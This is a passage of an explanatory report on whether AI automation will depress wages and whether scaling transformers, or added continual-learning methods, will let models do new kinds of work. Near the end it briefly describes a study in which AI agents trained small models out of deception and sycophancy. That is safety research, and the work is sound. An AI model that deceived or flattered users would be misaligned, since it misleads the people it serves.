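capital ÷ labour > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share they can't.

In one example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks. They then fall about 85% by the time machines can do ten-elevenths.

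Korinek and Suh don't model a delay between new work appearing and machines learning to do it, but their condition for labour to stay scarce can be used to roughly estimate the effect, if the newest jobs are treated as the tasks machines can't do. Their simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. If people kept only the newest 3.5% of work, labour would be scarce only with 0.965 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 28 units, so wages would collapse and stay low until capital had grown about sixfold. If people kept 26%, the threshold would be 0.74 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2.8 units, so labour would be scarce from the start. Wages recover similarly in one of Korinek and Suh's own scenarios, in which AI rapidly automates most tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. They collapse early on, then start rising again in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. The exact numbers depend on a very simple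 model of the economy, but a small remainder of human work doesn't seem enough to protect wages if automation comes faster than investment.

Pascual Restrepo, who co-wrote the 2018 model, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that machines will eventually be able to do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Under that assumption, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. If a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $8, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $8 an hour for the same work. As computing power keeps growing, almost all income goes to its owners and labour's share falls towards zero.

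Restrepo nevertheless shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much in the wider economy. This depends on workers not needing other scarce resources, such as land, for which the AI economy could outbid them.

Restrepo's results differ from Korinek and Suh's mainly because they compare wages after AI with different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AI has no computers, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which large amounts of machinery have already made labour scarce and well paid. In both models, workers end up with the wage they would earn if no machine could do any task. That wage is no lower than the one in Restrepo's starting economy, but it could be far lower than what people earn today.

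Restrepo also considers how wages change during the transition. They change gradually when computing power is the main limit. If the limit is instead that nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, the people who do them can earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as machines can do the last of their tasks. If AI always stayed a few years behind new work, some workers would always earn such premiums, but each premium would be brief. With a three-year delay, a person who worked for 42 years would have to move through 14 new occupations. If an occupation took two years to learn, they would have only one year to profit from it, and few people would bother to train.

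Autor and colleagues (2026) found that people in new job titles earn about 2% more than similar people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, or nearly 4% more if the title is linked to a new technology. Titles added since 2000 pay almost 5% more than older work, those added between 1980 and 2000 pay 1.6% more, and those added in the 1970s pay slightly less. This fits the idea that the premium fades as more people learn the skills, though recent titles might simply be better-paid kinds of work. Retrained models could make the premium fade within a few years instead of a few decades, because one training run gives the skill to every copy of the model.

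### Whether new work can replace the old

Autor and Thompson think automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Software took the simpler tasks from accounting clerks and left them the difficult ones, so between 1980 and 2018 their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, so more people could do the job, and employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%. If AI took over familiar tasks and left people the newest ones, many occupations would presumably change as accounting clerks' did, with higher wages and fewer workers.

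Autor and Thompson reject the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. They think new skills will keep becoming valuable, and that people may find work guiding AI systems or deciding which problems those systems should solve. Korinek and Suh's fixed list of small tasks does not allow for this. But Autor and Thompson also accept that new skills might not become valuable quickly enough, and that they usually benefit people other than those who lost their jobs. They note that teams of people and computers briefly beat the best computers at chess and Go, until the computers improved and no longer gained anything from human partners.

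The historical figures support their worry about speed. At a turnover of 0.4% to 1.2% a year, new kinds of work make up only about 4% to 11% of employment after a decade. Old work can disappear much faster. When American cities switched to mechanical telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, employment of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within ten years. Those workers could look for jobs in other occupations that had not been mechanized. If models took over many occupations in the same decade, new work would have to appear several times faster than it has since 1940 to replace the lost jobs.

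Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Narayanan is more optimistic about the longer run. He expects workers to control AI systems the way an operator controls a crane, and argues that cheaper work creates more demand for it. By his account, employment in software engineering grew about 10,000-fold while successive tools each made programmers several times more productive. But every new kind of program still required a programmer to use those tools. If a developer could retrain a model within a year or two, a new kind of work would require people only until the next version came out.

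## Whether scaling will stop being sufficient

Retraining lets models keep up with new work only if developers can keep making better models. People who doubt that they can often say scaling will "hit a wall", which may mean any of three things. More computing power and data could stop improving models, could keep improving them but cost more than anyone can pay, or could keep improving them at familiar work without making them better at learning unfamiliar work.

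If progress stopped today, or the money ran out, models would still fail at many existing jobs. To produce a machine that does every existing job but can't adapt to new ones, scaling would have to keep adding skills without adding the ability to learn new skills.

### What scaling laws predict

Researchers find a scaling law by training models of many sizes and fitting a curve to their errors. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that the pretraining error of language models fell with computing power C roughly as

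error ∝ C^(−0.05).

By this law, ten times the computing power lowers the error by 11%. Halving the error takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

times as much. The trend had no visible end, but each further step along it cost far more than the last.

The 2020 law also led developers to build networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls this the one mistake in settings otherwise close to the best available. DeepMind corrected the mistake in 2022 with the Chinchilla formula, which Patel used to estimate how much data larger models could save.

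The formula's constant E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the size and data terms, whose exponents are 0.34 and 0.28, takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as many weights (N) and 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as many training tokens (D). The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so it grows by a factor of

7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91.

That is much less than a million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2020 law has no E and so treats all error as reducible. DeepMind estimated that Chinchilla's total error was about 1.94, of which 1.69 was irreducible. Ninety-one times the computing power would therefore lower the total only to about 1.81.

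Small reductions in error can go with large changes in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining errors of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-4's error was about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). So the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from e^(−0.91) ≈ 40% to e^(−0.76) ≈ 47%. Nobody could have predicted the mathematics from those two percentages. A scaling law can predict a larger model's error quite well, but not which jobs the model will be able to do.

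### Walls that people predicted

Models kept improving after each of four warnings about the limits of scaling. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern recalls thinking before GPT-3 that the curves had started to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by the time models reached 100 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its error fell as the 2020 scaling law predicted. In Patel's *Will scaling work?* (December 2023), a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, the sceptic warns that high-quality text will run out within a year. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models (quoted in Willison, 2024). Lee published *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) a month later.

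The warnings of 2024 were partly right, though. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining error was only slightly lower than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from RL and other training after pretraining. Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

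The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured the error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. A more basic problem is that the chart plots error against time rather than computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as confirmation of his title but would like to see error plotted against computing power too. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the chart has flat years because larger pretraining runs brought little improvement or because the company chose to use its computing power elsewhere. GPT-4.5 was larger than the models around it and reached a lower error, so size still seems to have helped.

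Measures of ability don't show a slowdown either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps when each adopted large-scale RL for reasoning. If so, the speed-up may not repeat, but it hasn't faded yet. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns that AI has no equivalent of a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat, so claims that progress has stalled or leapt depend heavily on the test. Even so, there is currently very little evidence that scale has stopped improving models.

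### What further scaling would cost

A single training run is still cheap compared with what AI companies spend. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that, including RL, though commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks the largest Claude models probably used more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is quadrupling each year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

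Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible error takes 91 times as much compute. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that increase would cost about $13 billion at these prices, or roughly four months of Anthropic's current spending. Under the 2020 law, halving the total error takes a million times as much compute, which would cost $140 trillion, more than twice what all the world's workers earn in a year. Nobody knows how much more scaling the remaining jobs require, and therefore whether it is affordable.

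Spending can't quadruple every year for much longer. From $40 billion a year, it would pass $10 trillion, about a sixth of the world's total pay, in four years. Chips and electricity could run short sooner, because factories and power stations take years to build. Cheaper chips and better methods would get more out of each dollar, but growth at the present rate can probably last only a few more years.

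Text is harder to buy than computing power. The same Chinchilla step needs about twelve times as much data, and developers already train leading models on up to hundreds of trillions of tokens. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied how much past progress had depended on better text. They trained small models using different combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

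The larger of these two gains will stop if developers run out of both new text and better ways to filter existing text. Synthetic data (text generated by models) might replace it, but Patel and Han didn't test this. They say they have no active reason to expect a stall. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they suspect that big models gain less from careful filtering because such models have room to store a lot of low-quality text.

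The sceptic in Patel's 2023 debate thought scaling would fail for lack of text. A rough extrapolation of the scaling curves implied that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ operations and about 100,000 times more data than existed. That much computation is a billion times what was used to train most Claude models released in 2026, yet models of this generation already prove open conjectures in mathematics. The extrapolation failed because it considered only pretraining, not what RL and written reasoning would add.

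RL also has diminishing returns. Amodei reported that scores rise with the logarithm of training time, which makes gains predictable but increasingly expensive. If each doubling of RL adds three points to a test score, adding 30 points takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much RL. In 2025 Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that increasing RL training 10,000-fold improved scores about as much as letting a model reason 100 times longer when it answers. Developers could afford the first few tenfold increases because RL had used only a small part of their computing power. Once RL uses as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold increase will cost far more.

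Ord concluded that scaling up training would contribute less to future progress than many people expected. Models' abilities have grown quickly since then, so the returns can't have collapsed, but his reasoning about cost still holds. Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every use, which matters to an employer comparing the model's price with a wage.

### Whether anyone has tested scale by itself

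This report's question concerns transformers that are scaled up with no change of method, but no leading company has developed its models that way. In a 4 December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60 to 80% of progress.

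Kaplan's evidence includes models with almost the same pretraining error but very different abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
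| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 with heavy RL for reasoning. This training raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with hardly any change in pretraining error, while the larger GPT-4.5 gained only 10 points. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from different test configurations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), but the differences are large. A forecaster in 2023 who expected OpenAI only to scale up GPT-4's pretraining would have missed most of what happened. RL for reasoning is now part of the paradigm that developers are scaling, but it was a change of method when they introduced it.

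Scale still matters even when algorithms get credit for most of the progress, because many algorithmic improvements bring large gains only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent algorithmic progress in pretraining to a handful of such methods, including the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale.

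Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With the same labour, four times the research compute makes software progress 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. Part of the progress that seems to come from researchers' cleverness therefore comes from using more compute for experiments.

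Past progress came from both scale and new methods, so it doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough. In 2023, Patel forecast a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to AGI by 2040. A company that froze its methods today and only added computing power and data would probably progress more slowly than the recent trend.

### Better at familiar work but no more adaptable

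Developers usually measure pretraining error on text that resembles the training data. A model can do well there for reasons that won't help it elsewhere. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions for New York until their predictions were almost flawless. The internal map of the city still contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. A driver with such a map would do fine on familiar routes but get lost when a road closed. But in an earlier experiment, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an accurate internal picture of the board, so low error sometimes comes from understanding that could transfer.

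Patel's sceptic makes the more abstract objection that a trained model may be much worse at compression than the procedure that trained it. Training compresses a huge amount of text into the network's weights, and low error shows that the procedure did this well. Einstein was intelligent because he could discover relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards didn't make him more intelligent. Similarly, a model could have the concepts used in every existing occupation without being able to work out the ones a new occupation needs.

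Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says scale is now so large that the field must return to research, "just with big computers". He thinks the problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so. More contest problems would make the first student better at contests but wouldn't give them whatever the second student has.

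LeCun argues that a model trained to predict every word or pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter. He wants systems to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, and to learn from the consequences of their own actions as well as from watching. The publication Transformer reports that people who favour this approach think language models are unreliable on long tasks because the models have a poor grasp of cause and effect. A robot running a Meta system of this kind has moved objects it had never seen. That suggests the approach can generalise, but it doesn't show that a scaled-up transformer can't.

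Gwern gives a reason to expect the opposite. A small network trained on a little arithmetic can memorise each sum, but on a large enough dataset, memorising takes more room than a general method for adding, so training tends to produce the method. Similarly, training could produce general methods for learning once the tasks in the data are too varied to learn one by one. Gwern points to GPT-3, which was much better than GPT-2 at picking up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI hadn't designed it to do this. He also cites game-playing agents that did worse on unseen levels after training on hundreds of levels, but began to handle them after training on thousands.

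This argument depends on the training tasks being too varied to memorise, so it is weakest where developers buy a lot of practice close to each job. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a hint of that problem. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that developers hadn't aimed their RL at this set-up. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

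The best evidence against Sutskever and LeCun is that models with fixed weights went from almost total failure to human-level efficiency on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games during 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that improvement came from practising on similar games. The sceptics' general claim that scaled-up models don't become more adaptable now looks too strong, but it remains plausible for learning that takes months or requires new concepts, which those games don't test.

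### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on this point in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The respondents answered before the mathematical results and game scores of 2026. They were judging AGI, which many people take to include the ability to learn anything a person can, so a respondent who expected scaling to cover every existing job could still have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included large-scale RL for reasoning, which was only a few months old. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is newer, but the dates it collected allow for new methods, so they don't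 show whether scaling will stop being sufficient.

People inside the companies also disagree. Demis Hassabis thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. A company might do that even if it expected scaling to be enough, because a more efficient design would save it billions of dollars.

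### Observations that would separate the three claims

A good test would be to train a series of models with the same method and mix of data, each using ten times the computing power of the last. Developers already do this with smaller models to fit scaling laws. Researchers would then give every model ordinary tasks from existing jobs, along with a job invented after training that is unlike any RL environment. Each model would do the new job for several months while researchers recorded how much it improved.

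How much a model improves at the invented job matters more than where it starts. Suppose one model scores 60 in its first week and 62 in its sixth month, and a model with ten times the computing power goes from 75 to 77. The larger model is more skilled, but it has learned no more from experience. If it went from 75 to 90 instead, scale would have made it a better learner.

| If this claim is true | Skill at existing jobs | Improvement in the invented job | Cost of the next model |
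|---|---|---|---|
| Scale stops improving models | Levels off | Levels off | Could still be affordable |
| Scale becomes unaffordable | Still rising | Could still be rising | More than the extra ability would earn |
| Scale doesn't add adaptability | Still rising | Stays low | Could still be affordable |

Watching released models is a poor substitute for this test, partly because companies may now hold back on purpose. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for pretraining error and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself. On a chart of error against time, a deliberate pause would look the same as a failure of scaling. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model to tell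 the two apart, but the charts OpenAI and Anthropic have published leave that out.

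## How soon a missing ability to learn could be added

If scaling leaves models unable to learn on the job, developers could add the ability by another method. A machine that could do every existing job but not new ones would exist only until developers succeeded. Researchers already have several candidate methods, which differ mainly in where the system stores what it has learned.

### Notes that leave the weights alone

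The easiest method is to keep the weights fixed and improve the notes and past reasoning put in the context window. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning between moves. In its best run, it needed on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person, according to R&D World.

Notes can also work very well for facts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. Without the articles, the model answered none of the questions correctly. When software put the right article into its context window, it got every detail right on 91% of questions. It also answered every indirect question, such as which countries had needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

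In this experiment, the software always supplied the right article without having to search for it. In a job, noticing that an old note is relevant can be the hard part. A bookkeeper who once heard that a client's brother owns one of the client's suppliers should remember this when that supplier sends an odd invoice. The invoice doesn't mention the brother, so a search based on its text could easily miss a note about him. A model also can't read all its notes every time, because they eventually outgrow the context window, as the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out.

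### Repeated fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers could instead keep training a model on its new experience. But the same weights store everything the model has learned, so changing them to teach it one task can make it worse at others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce experts' answers, with a method they call self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question without help. The teacher has an expert's answer in its context window and assigns a probability to each token the student might have written at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own attempts and the teacher still writes much as the original model does, the required changes to the weights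 are less disruptive.

The table shows how well each method taught the model about the 2025 disasters.

| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught one model to answer chemistry questions, then to use software tools, and then to reason about medical cases. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation it kept all three.

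Three skills are far fewer than a career requires, and self-distillation has other limits. It needs about 2.5 times as much computing power as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, and it doesn't prevent all forgetting. It also needs expert answers to learn from, and a new occupation would have few of those at first. Larger models may benefit more, however. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion.

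*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become less of an obstacle. Larger networks forget less, and pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch. Developers already train each language model in several very different stages, which would not work if every stage erased the one before. But *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) still treats forgetting as a practical problem. The traditional remedy is to mix old training data with the new, but whoever is fine-tuning a model may not have the old data.

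The essay treats language models' difficulty with cumulative learning as a more serious weakness. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may also understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but don't reliably learn a new field as quickly as that experience would suggest. Preventing forgetting would preserve what a model learned on the job but wouldn't necessarily make it learn faster.

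### Training while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer that changes some of its weights as it reads. Its attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, a small training step makes it better at predicting the text it has just read. These steps change weights only in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers has an extra set of weights that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

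Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a network to update its weights as it reads, because it optimizes the weights to predict well without further changes. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulated these updates during pretraining and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would predict well after them.

At 128,000 tokens, a model of this kind with 3 billion weights predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer whose attention covered the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. However, it found a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary transformer.

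That 6% is about what the attention window would achieve alone, since a passkey placed at random has an 8,000 ÷ 128,000 ≈ 6% chance of falling within the last 8,000 tokens. For a text of 32,000 tokens the chance is 25%, and the model found the passkey 24% of the time. So the changed weights seem to have kept the general character of the text and almost none of its arbitrary details.

A model with this failure could still do a job if it could look up client numbers in a file. A more important limitation is that the model in the experiment learned only to predict text, from at most a book's length of it, whereas an employee spends months learning which actions work.

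### A network that writes the weight changes

Training steps take time, and Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has tried to avoid them. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads a document and directly outputs changes to a language model's weights. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window.

The second network doesn't output a new value for every weight. It produces a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which changes a table of weights W to

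W + αBA,

where B and A are two much smaller tables and α is a scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With the rank of 8 that Charakorn and colleagues mostly used, B and A contain only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers between them.

The researchers trained the second network on millions of passages with questions about them, rewarding changes to the language model that made it answer as if the passage were in its context window. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the changed model reached 82.5% of the performance it had with the passage in its context window. Updating the model with a new passage took less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for methods that train on each passage separately. On long documents, the model kept about 85% of its performance on one test but only about half on two others.

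The method can also damage the model's existing knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the usual questions. The original model scored 0.201 out of 1 from its own knowledge, but only 0.096 after absorbing the irrelevant sentence. They suspect this happened because the second network was trained only on questions about the absorbed text. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this, but they didn't test it.

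Self-distillation and Doc-to-LoRA are both limited by what the model can already understand, because they teach it to imitate the answers it gives with useful text in its context window. If it can't understand a textbook in that window, as Byrnes predicts for linear algebra, it has no good answers to imitate. Repetition might overcome this, since a model that absorbed the few sentences it did understand might understand a few more on the next reading, as a student does. None of these experiments tested whether that works over many rounds, which a job built on new concepts would require.

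### What products use, and whether they still belong to the current paradigm

Products in late 2026 seem to rely mostly on notes. Most chat services keep a written memory of each user, and programming agents read files of instructions that they or their users have written. When Anthropic set up agents in the summer to do alignment research, each agent started every round with a fresh context window and a file recording what it had tried before. Some companies also retrain their models often. Cursor has updated its coding model, Composer, from users' sessions as often as every five hours, but this improves one model that all users share and doesn't give a firm its own copy that has learned its habits.

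Whether these systems have continual learning depends partly on the definition. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) says that what a system takes in during use must persist and influence its later behaviour, but can be stored in either the weights or a separate memory. By that definition, a model that keeps lasting notes already learns continually, though perhaps badly.

A transformer with fixed weights and good notes still belongs to the current paradigm. Frequent retraining by the developer does too, though it doesn't count as adaptability. Training during use and Doc-to-LoRA keep the transformer but not its fixed weights, so a system that depended on them would fall outside the current paradigm. The engineering change would still be small. Doc-to-LoRA, for example, adds a network of 309 million weights to an otherwise unchanged model.

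People who say transformers will never learn new jobs and people who expect them to soon may disagree only about whether a transformer with an added ability to learn still counts as a transformer. Job forecasts depend much more on whether that ability can be added to a transformer or requires a completely different kind of system.

### Larger departures

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, want to build on world models instead, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an agent's own actions. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue, according to the publication Transformer. Besides the robot that moved unfamiliar objects, the field's best-known results are video worlds such as Google's Genie 3, where an AI agent can walk around for a few minutes but do little else. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company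 Odyssey, calls current general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience, with no human data. The strongest evidence for this approach is still AlphaZero, Silver's 2017 program, which beat the best chess engine after practising only against itself. Its chess skill didn't transfer to other games, but the same learning method worked for several. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a day, whereas most jobs offer none of these advantages. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April and has no product yet.

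Neurosymbolic systems combine a language model with explicit concepts and logical rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Unreasonable Labs, thinks people come up with new ideas by constantly revising a network of concepts, which a model with fixed weights can't do. His company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But Transformer's journalists got something that looked similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had published papers on such structures for decades. So the example doesn't show that the system can invent concepts that ordinary models can't.

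None of these approaches has yet produced a system that learns an ordinary office job. If one of them turns out to be necessary, it could take much longer to develop than an addition to a transformer would.

### Estimating the wait from past advances

In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even a completely new paradigm might not take long. He was addressing people who say language models can't become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years can be expected to last about n more.

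Suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last great advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of that interval. The transformer is nine years old. If those nine years are exactly three-quarters of the interval, the whole interval is twelve years and three remain. So there is a 25% chance that the next comparable advance comes within three years. In general, if the last advance came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

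t ÷ (a + t).

The probability reaches 50% when t equals a, which in this case is after nine years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen.

Checking the rule against history proves nothing, because the rule would pass with any list of dates, including an invented one. Alexander's list, for example, has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. If a forecaster had applied the rule every year in that gap, the outcome given a 25% chance would have happened only for forecasts made in the last quarter, from 1999 on, which is exactly 25% of the time. The same would be true of a gap of seven years or seven hundred. The rule also doesn't show whether 2026 is near the beginning or the end of a gap.

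The answer also depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable. The table applies the rule to the dates on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in writing (2024) | 2 years | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 53% |
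| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 5% | 14% |

If learning on the job needs only an advance like written reasoning, the rule gives it a better than even chance of arriving within three years. If it needs one as rare as the multi-layer perceptron, the chance is one in twenty. The rule doesn't determine how much is missing, so people who disagree about that will choose different rows.

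The rule's 25% also covers comparable advances that wouldn't let models learn on the job, such as a cheaper way to train them or a better way to generate video. If only half of comparable advances would let models learn on the job, the chance falls to about 12%.

Alexander thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait. Easy discoveries come first, but fields also attract more researchers as they grow, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI is starting to help them. He also thinks a new paradigm would spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the computing power. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have.

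The point about computing power is good, but a new paradigm may need other things that companies don't have. World models, for example, need huge amounts of first-person video of everyday tasks, and start-ups are collecting it by paying people to film themselves doing laundry. The expectation of a few months' delay also assumes that one of the existing ideas works. Alexander does show that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself put AGI decades away, but his 25% is much less informative because it mostly reflects the choice of the transformer as the starting point.

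### AI research as an existing job

A machine that could do every existing job could also do AI research, and might find the learning method it lacked. Its main advantage over the people who have looked for one would be that many copies of it could work at once. By Tadepalli's formula, ten times as much research labour with the same computing power makes progress 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast, so a search that would take people ten years would take about three.

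The best evidence that current models can do some of this research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

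The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

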